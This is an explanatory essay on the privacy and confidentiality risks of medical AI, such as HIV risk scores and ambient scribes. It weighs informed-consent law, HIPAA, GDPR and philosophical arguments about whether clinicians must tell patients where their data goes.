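# Privacy and Confidentiality Risks of Medical AI, and Whether Patients Should Be Told

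## Medical privacy, informed consent and the question AI raises

Medical privacy is the part of ethics and law that deals with who may learn about a patient's health and what they may do with that information. Many of the artificial intelligence (AI) tools that clinicians use run on patients' records or on recordings of their consultations. Some of these tools belong to companies that previously had no part in the consultation, and those companies may store the data, reuse it, or train new software on it. Ethicists, lawyers and doctors disagree about whether patients should be told.

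### One visit, two tools

A man in his thirties who has been sleeping badly might visit his primary care doctor in the United States. Before he sits down, software on the hospital's own computers has used his medical record to estimate his chance of contracting HIV, and the figure appears beside his chart. The doctor may use it in deciding whether to suggest PrEP, a drug treatment that prevents infection. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) cites a model of this kind, published in *Lancet HIV* in 2019. Such software is a decision-support system, which gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician.

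Meanwhile, a phone on the desk runs an ambient scribe, an AI tool that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the stages. The microphone picks up the voices and any other sound in the room. The device digitizes the sound and sends some or all of the data for processing, in this case to the company that sells the scribe. Speech-recognition software produces a transcript, a language model rewrites it as a clinical note, and the doctor corrects and signs the draft. Some products store the audio first, while others process it as it arrives.

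A patient tells his doctor about his sleep, a break-up and his brother's drinking while an AI scribe records the visit. A doctor typing the note by hand would probably have left out the brother, who never agreed to any of this. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026), an observation and interview study, notes that transcripts and recordings contain far more than a standard note and could be requested in a complaint or malpractice case.

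A data flow is the movement of patient information from one holder to another for a given purpose. The HIV score involves no flow out of the hospital, while the scribe involves at least one, from the consulting room to the company, to write the note. If the company then keeps the recording to improve its product, that is a secondary use, meaning a use of patient data for something other than that patient's care.

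### Privacy and confidentiality

Privacy and confidentiality are different, though people often use the words as synonyms. Privacy is a person's claim to control who learns or uses facts about them. Confidentiality is the duty of someone entrusted with a patient's information not to share it beyond what the patient may expect. Montanari Vergallo, Campanozzi and colleagues (2025), in *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?*, treat confidentiality as one of the main protections of privacy between doctor and patient, and trace its recognition in medicine back to Hippocrates.

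Everyone has a duty to respect a patient's privacy, but only those who have accepted the patient's trust have a duty of confidentiality. A thief who copies a hospital's files invades the patients' privacy but does not breach confidentiality, because no patient confided in him. A doctor who mentions a patient's HIV score at a dinner party invades the patient's privacy and breaches confidentiality.

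The HIV score stays inside the hospital, so the hospital has kept the man's information confidential. He might still have a complaint about privacy, because the hospital used facts he had given for other reasons to infer something rather intimate that he had told nobody and may not have known. The dispute over the scribe is mostly about confidentiality, and it depends on what a patient may expect. Patients have long understood that nurses, laboratories and billing offices see parts of their records. It is much less clear whether they expect a software company to receive everything they said in the room.

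Patients' expectations depend partly on what they have been told, so confidentiality is hard to separate from disclosure. Once a hospital has explained a data flow, patients can no longer say it surprised them, and a practice that might have looked like a breach starts to look routine. This is a reason to tell patients, but also to be suspicious of a hospital that discloses the data flow deep in a form.

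Confidentiality has a practical purpose as well as a moral one, because patients who distrust the listener say less. In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*, Gerke and Simon (2025) describe a hypothetical patient who wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing new symptoms. The patient declines the AI scribe, not wanting audio evidence of drug use, but gives in when the doctor explains that the practice now relies on it. When the doctor later invites further questions, the patient asks none and never mentions the symptoms.

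### Informed consent and its two tests

Medicine already has a practice for informing patients, called informed consent. The term covers both an ethical ideal, based on respect for a person's right to decide about their own body, and a legal doctrine that lets patients sue. Gerke and Simon think the ethical duty probably goes further than the legal one.

The American legal doctrine of informed consent dates from around 1960. According to Cohen, a patient who sues must show that the physician failed to disclose a specific risk they were legally required to disclose, that the risk then came true, and that disclosure would have led the patient, or a prudent person in the patient's position, to choose differently. The claim fails if an exception applies, such as an emergency. Courts disagree mainly about what physicians must disclose, and US jurisdictions split roughly evenly between two tests.

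Under the reasonable-physician test, which the Kansas Supreme Court stated in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), a doctor must disclose what a reasonable practitioner would disclose in the same circumstances. Under the reasonable-patient test, a doctor must disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. The leading case for this test is the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972).

In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI, had severe back pain, and the neurosurgeon William Spence operated on his spine. Canterbury recovered normally for about a day, then fell while unattended at his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence testified that paralysis could follow about one percent of such operations. He had not told Canterbury about this risk, and thought that doing so was bad practice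 because it might frighten patients away from surgery they needed. The trial judge ruled for the defendants without letting the jury decide. The appeals court reversed the ruling and ordered a new trial.

Most courts at the time based the duty to disclose on professional custom. The appeals court doubted that any real custom existed on what to tell patients, and worried that mere silence would be mistaken for one. More fundamentally, it objected that a test based on custom lets physicians alone decide how much patients may know. It held instead that a risk is material when a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance" to it in deciding on the treatment. By extension, material information is whatever a reasonable patient would find significant in deciding whether to accept care. The court excused doctors from discussing dangers that people of average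 sophistication already know, such as infection after surgery, and allowed them to withhold information in emergencies or when disclosure itself would seriously harm the patient.

For the HIV score, the two tests could give different answers. Custom favours silence. In an extract reproduced in Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), the health-law scholar Michelle Mello and her colleagues observe that doctors do not usually discuss decision-support tools such as automatic electrocardiogram readers, even though these affect treatment. A reasonable patient, though, might well care that the score was used. Cohen reads the case law as generally imposing no liability on doctors who don't mention AI that helps them form a recommendation. He sees possible exceptions, for instance where the patient asks or where the software plays an unusually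 large part. Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, which would leave a conversation about PrEP outside the doctrine.

The informed consent doctrine fits the scribe even less well. *Canterbury* ties the duty to the moment when a patient decides on a treatment, and makes the doctor liable only if an undisclosed risk of that treatment comes true. Recording a conversation is not a treatment, so if the scribe company leaked the man's remarks about his break-up, he would be harmed, but not by a medical risk. Gerke and Simon conclude that the doctrine does not appear to oblige a doctor to tell patients about a scribe, since the tool plays no part in the doctor's decisions and is unlikely to count as a procedure or treatment. The argument that patients should know where their information goes therefore needs another basis, in ethics or privacy law.

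### The American scheme

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the Privacy Rule that puts it into practice. The rule binds insurers, the clearinghouses that process health data, and any clinician or hospital that handles insurance claims or similar transactions electronically. It protects identifiable health information in any form, including speech, and calls it "protected health information." This includes both the man's record and his conversation with the doctor.

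A hospital may not use or share protected health information unless the rule permits it or the patient authorises it in writing. The broadest permission covers treatment, payment and "health care operations", a term that includes quality reviews, audits, staff evaluation and business planning. HHS describes asking for the patient's consent as optional for all these purposes, except for most uses of psychotherapy notes. The HIV score clearly falls under treatment, so the hospital can compute it without telling the patient.

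An outside company that handles protected health information on behalf of a hospital, clinician or insurer is a business associate, and Gerke and Simon think that a scribe company probably is one. The hospital must sign a contract with the company that imposes safeguards, and the contract may not allow any use of the information that would violate the rule. HIPAA then lets the hospital send the company the audio without the patient's permission, although wiretapping law may still require his consent to the recording.

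De-identified data is another matter entirely, because HIPAA puts no restrictions on it. These are records from which somebody has removed identifying details to a legal standard, and HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* names two ways to meet that standard:

- **Safe Harbor.** The hospital removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and must not actually know that what remains could identify someone. The list, in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (the eCFR is the US government's online edition of federal regulations), includes names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs and voice prints. Dates must shrink to the year, and ages over 89 to a single category of 90 or older. The first three digits of a postal code may stay only if more than 20,000 people live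 in the area they cover.
- **Expert Determination.** A person with suitable statistical training finds that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify anyone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results.

How well either method hides people's identities in practice is an empirical question. HHS counts de-identifying records as one of the hospital's own operations, so a hospital needs no permission to de-identify the man's record or to share the de-identified version with anyone it likes. Scribe recordings are harder to de-identify, since a voice can identify its owner. Gerke and Simon suggest that a hospital might have to alter the voice, or else destroy the recording and keep only a de-identified transcript, in which case the doctor could no longer check the note against what the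 patient said.

### The European terms

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and of which Britain keeps its own version, protects any information about an identified or identifiable person and gives health data extra protection. The controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor works on the controller's behalf. In a European version of the visit, the hospital would be the controller and the scribe company its processor. If the company began using the recordings for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use and would need its own legal basis. Pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name and somebody keeps the key separately, remains personal data, at least for whoever holds the key. Only truly anonymous data falls outside the regulation. HIPAA is looser. A US hospital may attach a re-identification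 code and still treat the records as de-identified, as long as it does not derive the code from information about the patient or share the means of decoding it.

### Two questions and three views

Whether the man should know that AI influenced a decision about him is a separate question from whether he should know where his information went, but writers on medical AI often treat them as one. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, note that "consent for medical AI" can mean consent to the treatment itself, disclosure of the AI's part in choosing it, or lawful processing of the patient's data. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report* (2025), on AI in colorectal surgery, recommends documenting consent to treatment, data use and AI development separately.

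The two tools show why it helps to separate the two questions. The HIV score may change what the doctor recommends but sends no data outside the hospital, while the scribe sends out a great deal of data but does not affect the recommendation. A risk score that ran on an outside company's servers would raise both questions, and answering one would not settle the other.

Much of the best-known writing concerns AI's influence on medical decisions. Cohen mentions data privacy but sets it aside as a separate issue. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, examines the safety risks that others have cited as reasons to tell patients: manipulated inputs, poor performance in new settings, and bias. Kuhn thinks a patient might reasonably ask other kinds of questions about an AI scribe: whether anyone keeps the recording, who can access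 it, whether the company trains its models on it, and whether refusing will affect care. These questions would remain even if the scribe never made a mistake. This section is about where patients' information goes, and it draws on the debate about influence where those arguments also apply.

The three main views differ partly over whether to tell patients at all and partly over whether telling them is enough. Notification only informs patients, while consent also asks their permission and lets them refuse.

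One view is that patients should be told about AI because of where their data goes, however accurate the tool is. *Beyond human ears* (2025) raises the worry that patients who speak about a health problem may not expect their words to train commercial AI. Hatherley rejects what he calls the disclosure thesis, the claim that clinicians are ethically obligated to tell patients when they use medical machine learning. He argues that hospitals should fix a risky tool or keep it out of the clinic instead of passing the risk to patients through a warning. A middle view, which Gerke calls "proportionate transparency" in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), bases how much patients are told on how risky the tool is. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (2026) proposes a simple notice for low-risk tools and a full consent process, with the right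 to refuse, for high-risk ones.

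## The case that privacy risk creates its own duty to tell patients

Pieces of the argument that patients should know where AI sends their information appear across the writing on medical AI, but few writers put them together, so the version below is a reconstruction:

1. Patients tell clinicians private things in order to get care, and clinicians accept them on that understanding.
2. Some AI tools pass this information to a new party or put it to a new purpose.
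3. The patient bears the risk of exposure, and that risk may not lapse when treatment ends.
4. Patients cannot object to something they do not know about.
5. A clinician who has accepted a confidence owes the patient a chance to object before exposing it to such a risk.
6. So the clinician must tell the patient.

Most of these steps describe what happens, but the duty to tell patients depends on the moral claim that clinicians owe them a chance to object. Someone could accept every other step and still think that the clinician's job is to keep the risk low and that telling patients about it is optional.

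Patients confide in clinicians to get care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Medicine* notes that clinicians generally try to meet patients' reasonable expectations of privacy, and that state and national laws require them to.

Medical AI can bring new parties into even a routine eye test. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration allowed onto the market in 2018, analyses photographs of diabetic patients' retinas and recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year, without a doctor having to interpret the image. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that the device needs an internet connection to the company's servers. AI can also change the purpose of a test. Montanari Vergallo and colleagues describe a 2021 report to the Council of Europe which warned that doctors might order extra tests to produce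 training data for AI rather than because the patient needed them.

The risk from exposed data also lasts longer than most medical risks. Jerry Canterbury's paralysis appeared about a day after his operation, whereas someone who copies a recording today could still use it in twenty years. *Physicians' ethical concerns about artificial intelligence in medicine* quotes an interview in which a chest physician imagined being a patient with AIDS whose data had got out: "Wherever I go this issue will confront me." A patient can't change a diagnosis the way they can change a stolen password. The risk does depend on what the company keeps, though, and there is much less to steal if it deletes the audio once the note is written.

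*Machine Learning Applications in Healthcare and the Role of Informed Consent* argues that respecting patients' autonomy includes letting them opt out, which they can do only if they know about the tool. It adds that hospitals now feed patients' health data to machine learning without asking. This argument supports letting patients refuse the tool as well as telling them about it. A patient who hears about an AI scribe but has no way to refuse it can only leave or keep quiet, and the patient in Gerke and Simon's cannabis example kept quiet. If the duty to tell patients rests on giving them a chance to object, the doctor has to tell them before the recording starts and be willing to switch it off.

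### The HIV score and the scribe

The argument applies differently to the two tools used in the man's visit to his doctor. The HIV score does not share his information with anyone new and arguably does not use it for a new purpose, so under this argument the doctor has no duty to mention it. Any complaint he has about the inference itself concerns privacy, not confidentiality.

Every step of this argument applies to the scribe. The case for telling the patient is strongest if the company keeps the recording to improve its product, and weaker if it deletes everything after drafting the note. A leak would also expose his brother, whose drinking came up, but the brother confided in a sibling rather than a doctor, so the argument gives him no claim to be told.

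If the hospital bought an HIV score that ran on an outside company's servers, the doctor would then have a duty to tell the man about it, even though the score and the medical advice were the same.

### Why the duty would be separate

Most arguments for telling patients about AI depend on how it affects their treatment. DataEthics' *Do Patients Need to Know When AI is Part of Their Treatment*, a typical example, bases the case for disclosure on protecting patients from harm, promoting their autonomy and maintaining trust, and limits disclosure to serious medical decisions. It doesn't mention privacy. By this reasoning, a doctor could use an AI scribe without telling patients.

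The confidentiality argument covers a different set of cases. It would apply to a scribe that made no errors, and to an outside company's risk score that the doctor glanced at and ignored, because the patient's record would already have left the hospital. It would also apply to software that only booked appointments, if the company that made it kept the patient's reasons for coming in. It would not apply to a dangerously inaccurate tool that runs entirely inside the hospital, though patients may well have a claim to know about that tool on other grounds.

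This independence also matters because the doctrine of informed consent gives little support for disclosing AI. Cohen looks beyond the case law to seven standard philosophical justifications for informed consent: protecting patients, respecting their autonomy, preventing abuse, maintaining trust, self-ownership, personal integrity, and freedom from domination. He finds that none of them clearly requires doctors to disclose AI's part in a recommendation. Doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and recent patients, and nobody thinks that failing to list these violates a patient's autonomy. Disclosure would not clearly protect patients either, because most could not tell whether using a complex system in their case was good for them.

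Cohen doesn't ask how these reasons would apply to a data flow, where some of them are stronger. A doctor's memory of a lecture doesn't send the patient's secrets anywhere. And although few patients can judge whether a model improves their care, most can judge how exposure would harm them. The man knows who his employer is and what his family would think. Cohen also allows that a patient who agrees to an operation by one surgeon has a serious complaint if another takes over once he is unconscious. Confiding in a doctor while a company listens is somewhat similar, although nobody touches the patient's body.

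Cohen's warning about excessive disclosure is harder to answer. Patients can take in only so much, and a long list of trivial facts hides the important ones. Hospitals share data with so many companies that a duty to mention every new recipient would be unworkable. The argument needs a way to identify the data flows that matter.

### Kiener on risks that doctors must disclose

One way to make this case is to treat the exposure of patient data like any other risk. The philosopher Kiener (2020) argues in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks* that doctors must sometimes tell patients about the risk of a cyberattack on medical AI. He makes similar arguments about bias and "mismatch", where a system's assumptions do not fit a particular patient, but those risks concern the AI's accuracy rather than privacy.

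He starts from two criteria widely accepted in medical ethics and law, the nature of a risk and its likelihood. Its nature is how bad the outcome would be, including what it would mean to this particular patient. A concert pianist, for example, will care more than most people about slight paralysis in the hands. Its likelihood is the probability of the outcome. A doctor must disclose a risk when its nature and likelihood together pass a threshold, judged from the standpoint of both a reasonable patient and the actual one. A doctor may therefore have to disclose a very unlikely outcome if it is bad enough. After *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a 2015 decision of the UK Supreme Court, scholars have argued that the duty to disclose covers a risk of paralysis well below one percent.

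Kiener then applies the criteria to "input attacks", in which an attacker alters the data going into an AI system but not the system itself. Changes to the pixels of an MRI scan that are too small for a human to notice can make a system classify benign tissue as malignant with over 99 percent confidence. The patient might then have chemotherapy for a cancer that does not exist. A surgeon relying on altered images might blind or paralyse a patient.

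These outcomes are bad, and Kiener thinks the attacker's intent makes them worse. Someone who steps on your toes by accident harms you, but someone who does it deliberately also wrongs you by violating your rights, and people reasonably care more about that. As evidence of how likely attacks are, he cites attacks on hospitals in Britain and the Czech Republic, and a 600 percent rise in some kinds of cyberattack after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

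A doctor needs a patient's informed consent to interfere with their body, and leaving out a risk that passes the threshold makes that consent invalid. Other parts of medicine, such as prescribing a drug, do not require consent in this sense, but a doctor who leaves out such a risk still breaches a wider duty to warn patients about potentially harmful consequences.

Kiener argues that the risk of an input attack is inherent in every procedure that relies on this kind of AI, because an attack needs no fault in the software and no mistake by the doctor. This matters because several US courts have held that doctors must disclose only the risks inherent in a procedure, not the dangers of doing it badly. A criminal's interference seems even further removed from the procedure than a doctor's error, and doctors are not experts in crime, but Kiener replies that a reasonable patient would hardly lose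 interest in a risk because it involved a crime. He also imagines a patient choosing between two treatments that are identical except that one uses AI, which brings an extra benefit and a risk of attack. A doctor who mentioned only the benefit would be giving one-sided advice.

Kiener's argument is about attackers who corrupt a diagnosis. He mentions the theft of medical records only in passing, so his argument would need some adapting to cover confidentiality.

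His reply about inherent risks is the part of his argument that applies least well to privacy. Data theft looks more like the danger of a procedure done badly, because thieves usually have to break in and better security can keep them out. But many tools inherently send data to the company. A scribe that runs on the company's servers cannot work without sending them the conversation. This happens at every visit, so its likelihood is 100 percent and only its nature is open to argument.

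Attacks on hospitals show that health data attracts criminals, but they are weak evidence of how often AI scribe companies lose recordings. Hospitals also faced the risk of theft long before they bought AI tools. The scribe adds another company that holds the data, with a fuller record of the visit than the hospital would otherwise have had.

His distinction between harming and wronging people fits confidentiality better than it fits his own examples. A company employee who listens to the man's recording out of curiosity wrongs him, even if the man never finds out and nothing else happens. The comparison of treatments fits too, because a doctor can nearly always offer the same visit without the scribe. If she says that the scribe will let her look at the patient instead of the keyboard, she should also say who else will have the recording.

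The wider duty to warn may be the most useful part, because informed consent probably doesn't cover the use of an AI scribe, but a doctor can have a duty to warn even when she doesn't need consent. Kiener developed this point for prescriptions, and would need a further argument to show that the consequences doctors must warn about include a loss of confidentiality. That seems a fairly small step, since doctors already have a duty to keep patients' information confidential.

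### Contextual integrity

Doctors share patients' information with laboratories, specialists and billing offices without asking each time. Anyone who defends a duty to tell patients has to explain why sharing it with a scribe company is different. The best-known theory that could explain this is contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people gave it. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) introduced the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places.

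*Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) describes a flow of information by three features: the actors (the person the information is about, the sender and the recipient), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which means the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence, with permission or because the law requires it. A change in any of these features can break the norms of the setting. Control by the patient is only one of many possible terms, so Nissenbaum rejects the common idea that privacy simply *is* control over information about oneself. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) gives the example that patients accept a doctor sharing their information with specialists but would be shocked if the doctor sold it to a marketing company.

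On this account, the scribe may change all three features. The recipient is a software company, the information is an entire conversation instead of a summary, and the contract may let the company reuse it. The HIV score changes less. The recipient is still the man's doctor, but the hospital has created a new type of information, a prediction about his future. So contextual integrity can explain his unease about the score, but the duty of confidentiality cannot.

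A new practice can break a privacy norm and still be justified. Critics have called the theory conservative because it measures new practices against old ones, and Nissenbaum (2007), in *Privacy in Context*, partly accepts the charge. She says that a breach is a reason to be suspicious of a change, but that some changes will turn out to be welcome. In her 2015 article, she judges a change by asking first who gains and who loses, then whether that is fair and respects wider values such as freedom from discrimination, and finally whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting, which in medicine include curing disease and relieving pain.

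Using a scribe to write the note might pass all of these tests, since it saves the doctor typing and may let her pay more attention to the patient. Training a commercial product on the recording is harder to justify, because the company gets most of the benefit while the patient bears the risk. That could change if the product later improved care for everyone, which is hard to predict.

The theory has drawn serious criticism, including from people who care about privacy. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Diamantis (2025) argues that the theory is too indeterminate to use in court. For a new technology, a judge must pick an older practice to compare it with and then weigh broad values against each other. Diamantis expects companies to win most of those arguments because they have better lawyers and long experience of litigation. A scribe company would compare its product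 to the typist who used to transcribe a doctor's dictation, while the patient would compare it to a stranger sitting in the corner with a tape recorder, and both comparisons have some merit.

This is a strong objection to making contextual integrity a legal rule. It is a weaker objection to using the theory to guide a doctor or hospital in deciding what to tell patients, since they can ask which data flows would surprise their patients, and surveys can help answer that.

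More fundamentally, contextual integrity does not lead directly to a duty to tell. Nissenbaum is sceptical of notices. Her 2011 essay, which is mainly about websites, describes a "transparency paradox". A notice that covers every flow and exception is too long for anyone to read, while a short one leaves out details that matter, such as who the business associates are and how they will use the data. Medical consent faces the same problem, but she thinks it works anyway because patients trust the system behind the form: the doctor's long training, the licensing boards, the professional codes, and a belief that the institution wants them to get well.

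A patient who agrees to an AI scribe because he trusts his doctor is also trusting a company that may have none of these safeguards. Telling him about the company helps only if he understands that its obligations differ from his doctor's. Some uses of patient data would be wrong however well they were explained. For example, a hospital that sold patients' conversations to advertisers would betray them even if it announced the sale. Hatherley takes a similar view of dangerous tools.

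### What frightened patients leave out

Another argument for taking exposure seriously is that it can lead patients to withhold information, as the patient in the cannabis example did. Montanari Vergallo and colleagues argue that doctors then make worse diagnoses. Some patients may avoid care altogether. Nissenbaum gives the example of people who avoid treatment for a stigmatised condition, and points out that if it is a sexually transmitted disease, the whole community is at risk. If the man with the HIV score fears that a company will keep what he says about his sex life, he may never discuss PrEP, which would also put his partners at greater risk.

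These claims are plausible, but they are predictions. Cohen considers a similar argument about trust and doubts that fear of AI would lead many people to delay or avoid care. He was thinking of AI's influence on treatment. People might react more strongly to being recorded, but that would need evidence.

Even if the predictions are right, they don't clearly support telling patients. Patients hold back when they know about the recording, so a doctor who wanted only the fullest possible history might do best to keep quiet about the scribe. But she would be getting that history by letting the patient believe they were alone, and if he found out, he might never be frank with a doctor again. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* argues that leaving out AI's involvement in a diagnosis may amount to "a form of deceit", and the charge seems at least as fair when a doctor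 fails to mention a third party to the conversation. Kiener points out that patients know doctors have prejudices but tend to assume machines do not, so silence about a machine's bias leaves them with a false belief, as silence about a scribe can.

The need for patients to speak frankly is therefore a stronger reason to limit where their data goes than to tell them where it goes. A clinic whose AI scribe deleted its recordings could tell patients so, and they would probably hold back less than if the clinic had to admit that the company kept everything.

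### Who rests disclosure on privacy

Several authors and official bodies say that patients should hear about data, but few treat this as a duty in its own right. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to a checklist. A team at Ulm University searched for guidance on consent to AI screening for diabetic eye disease and found 537 records. Only four articles were relevant, and none specified what to tell patients. A broader search on AI and informed consent produced eleven more. From these the team drew eight new items to disclose, two of which concern security and data: the risk of cyberattack, and whether and how anyone processes the patient's data. The team adds that patients who fear becoming research subjects during a routine examination would want to know whether the system keeps learning from new cases. The list covers only informed consent to a diagnosis,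 however, so it gives no guidance on AI scribes.

Montanari Vergallo and colleagues go further, saying that doctors should explain what data the AI uses, how it is shared with outside parties and what protects it, and should be open about possible breaches. They report that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics asked governments to ensure that people know when someone is analysing their personal data and consent to it, without this ever hindering their access to care. As they describe it, the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance warned that duties of confidentiality might not be enough to protect data used for health AI, and called for clearer and more comprehensive data management plans. That puts the burden more on institutions than on the treating doctor. *Explainable AI in radiology*, a white paper from the Italian Society of Medical and Interventional Radiology, says that sharing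 data raises particular ethical questions when a for-profit company is involved, and that openness about the whole process should increase trust.

*Machine Learning Applications in Healthcare and the Role of Informed Consent* offers three ethical arguments for asking patients' permission, only one of which concerns data. The others are that disclosure helps doctors and patients decide together, and that it brings more human scrutiny to the machine's suggestions. The authors take seriously the practical objections that doctors are short of time, that many do not understand the technology, and that a conversation about software can crowd out one about treatment. They conclude that asking for consent is better and that medicine should prepare to require it, but they excuse doctors who do not yet ask.

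Their objections are weaker against a narrow duty about data. A doctor who cannot explain how a language model works can still tell a patient that a company will record the visit, how long it will keep the recording, and that she will gladly turn the recording off if asked. This takes perhaps twenty seconds if someone at the hospital has already found out these details.

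## The case that clinicians have no such duty

In his doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2023) argued that clinicians must tell patients about medical machine learning whatever the system and however they use it, partly because of risks to privacy and confidentiality. In an article published a year later, he rejects this general duty and does not discuss those risks again.

He defends a fairly narrow claim. He asks only whether a clinician who says nothing does something wrong, not whether telling patients would be prudent or admirable. He also considers only decision-support systems that are "locked", meaning that their settings stay fixed after regulators assess them or hospitals install them. This excludes surgical robots, as well as adaptive systems, which keep learning from new patients. His argument covers the man's HIV score if it is locked, but not the ambient scribe,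 which gives the doctor no advice.

### Hatherley's four replies

The argument from risk is that patients should be told how these systems can harm them, including through the input attacks that worry Kiener, poor performance in a new hospital, and bias. Hatherley thinks attackers are more likely to want to defraud insurers than to harm patients. He cites research in which simple detectors scored over 98 percent at telling altered inputs from genuine ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50. If a system performs badly in new settings, he argues, the hospital should test it in the background before anyone acts on its results, monitor it afterwards, or not use it. He adds that doctors have biases too, and nobody expects them to disclose these to patients. Kiener's answer is that people stop checking machines they have come to rely on. Hatherley replies that experts often reject an algorithm's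 advice in favour of their own judgement. He calls it plausible that doctors act on their own biases more readily than on a machine's, but he does not show that they do.

The argument from rights relies on a patient's right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI, which the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend. Patients can use this right only if they know that AI is involved. A weak form of the right covers only decisions that AI makes alone, which excludes decision-support systems because a doctor always takes part. The disclosure thesis therefore depends on the strong form, which covers any involvement of AI. Hatherley examines one justification for it, that patients may act on rational concerns about the future, such as the fear that a few firms will monopolise diagnosis. He thinks this reasoning would also give patients a right to refuse managed care, the American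 arrangement that gives doctors financial reasons to limit treatment. Patients have long had rational concerns about managed care, but they have no right to refuse it. The strong right would also become expensive once manufacturers build machine learning into X-ray and MRI machines, because a hospital might have to keep a second set of equipment for patients who object.

Ploug and his co-authors still want patients to have rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to a second opinion, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*. Hatherley's point about cost is strong for scanners but weak for scribes, since clinicians without a scribe can usually type notes on the computers they already have.

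The argument from materiality comes from Jessica Findley and her colleagues, who hold that information is probably material if learning it would lead many patients to change their decision. They expect learning about the use of AI to have that effect, because people tend to avoid algorithms even when these outperform humans. Hatherley answers that researchers have observed this aversion towards algorithms, not towards doctors who consult them. He adds that the aversion is irrational, so a reasonable patient would not share it. Most importantly, he denies that patients' preferences can settle what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment on learning that their doctor was gay, but the doctor would still have no duty to tell them.

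That example is convincing about preferences in general but less so about data. A doctor's sexuality is a fact about the doctor, and patients have no claim to it. But a patient who wants to know which company has a recording of his voice is asking about his own information, and it would be odd to call him prejudiced.

The autonomy argument for disclosure is that software can bring someone else's values into a decision that belongs to the patient. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, favours treatments likely to lengthen life over those likely to preserve its quality, and some patients would choose the opposite. An opaque system may also leave the doctor unable to say why she diagnosed one condition rather than another. Hatherley replies that patients can still choose for themselves if the doctor knows which values the software contains and discusses the options properly. Textbooks contain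 values too, and doctors do not have to tell patients which ones they use. He doubts that opacity limits doctors this much, but if it does, telling patients about the software will not enable the doctor to explain the diagnosis. The weakness in his reply is that it depends on the doctor knowing the software's values, and a busy doctor may have no idea what the software was built to maximise.

### Cohen's comparison

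Two of these replies by Hatherley rely on Cohen's comparison between AI and the lectures, journals and past patients that also shape a doctor's advice. Cohen tests the comparison on a doctor who chooses treatments by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Any reasonable patient would want to know that the doctor was doing this. Some people would say opaque software is more like the toy than like a journal.

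Cohen thinks medical AI is more like aspirin than a Magic 8-Ball. Doctors can prescribe a drug without understanding how it works if they have good reason to believe that it does, such as a regulator's review or clinical trials, whereas nobody has good reason to believe an 8-Ball. He therefore finds the ethical case for disclosure strongest where the doctor lacks good grounds for trusting the software, or where hospital policy or an insurer's payment rules make it hard for her to depart from its advice.

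He also warns that a special rule for AI would not be neutral. He compares it to laws that punish people for failing to disclose HIV before sex but do not treat other conditions this way, and to consent requirements for abortion that lawmakers often design to discourage women from having one. A warning about AI could likewise make patients think something is wrong with it, and some might then reject good advice.

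Cohen also takes seriously a competing comparison, in which a patient goes to see a famous diagnostician and a junior colleague secretly makes the diagnosis instead. If the software is like the junior colleague, keeping quiet about it looks much worse. Cohen thinks this comparison fits better the more automatically the doctor adopts the software's recommendations. Either comparison applies to the HIV score but not to the scribe.

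### Disclosure as absolution

Hatherley also argues, more broadly, that disclosure could protect hospitals and developers instead of patients. Many of the worries behind the disclosure thesis are about tools that developers designed badly or that hospitals introduced too early or used for the wrong purpose. If doctors have a duty to warn patients about such tools, hospitals and developers can use the warning to deflect blame when something goes wrong. People may also come to accept bad uses of AI because doctors disclosed them. Patients could then end up worse off than if nobody had told them anything.

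Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, explain that people turn to consent whenever a practice looks doubtful because it can make an otherwise wrong or illegal act permissible. They argue that consent has this power only over choices that depend on a patient's own values, such as whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before a therapy appointment. Neither the patient nor the clinician can usually opt out of an automatic alert in the medical record that flags patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals need good evidence for either tool before using it, and a patient's consent can't make up for missing evidence. Cohen sees a strong reason to disclose when a doctor lacks grounds for trusting the software. Spector-Bagdady and London reply that if the doctor has credible reason to think a tool is faulty, asking for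 consent does not make using it acceptable.

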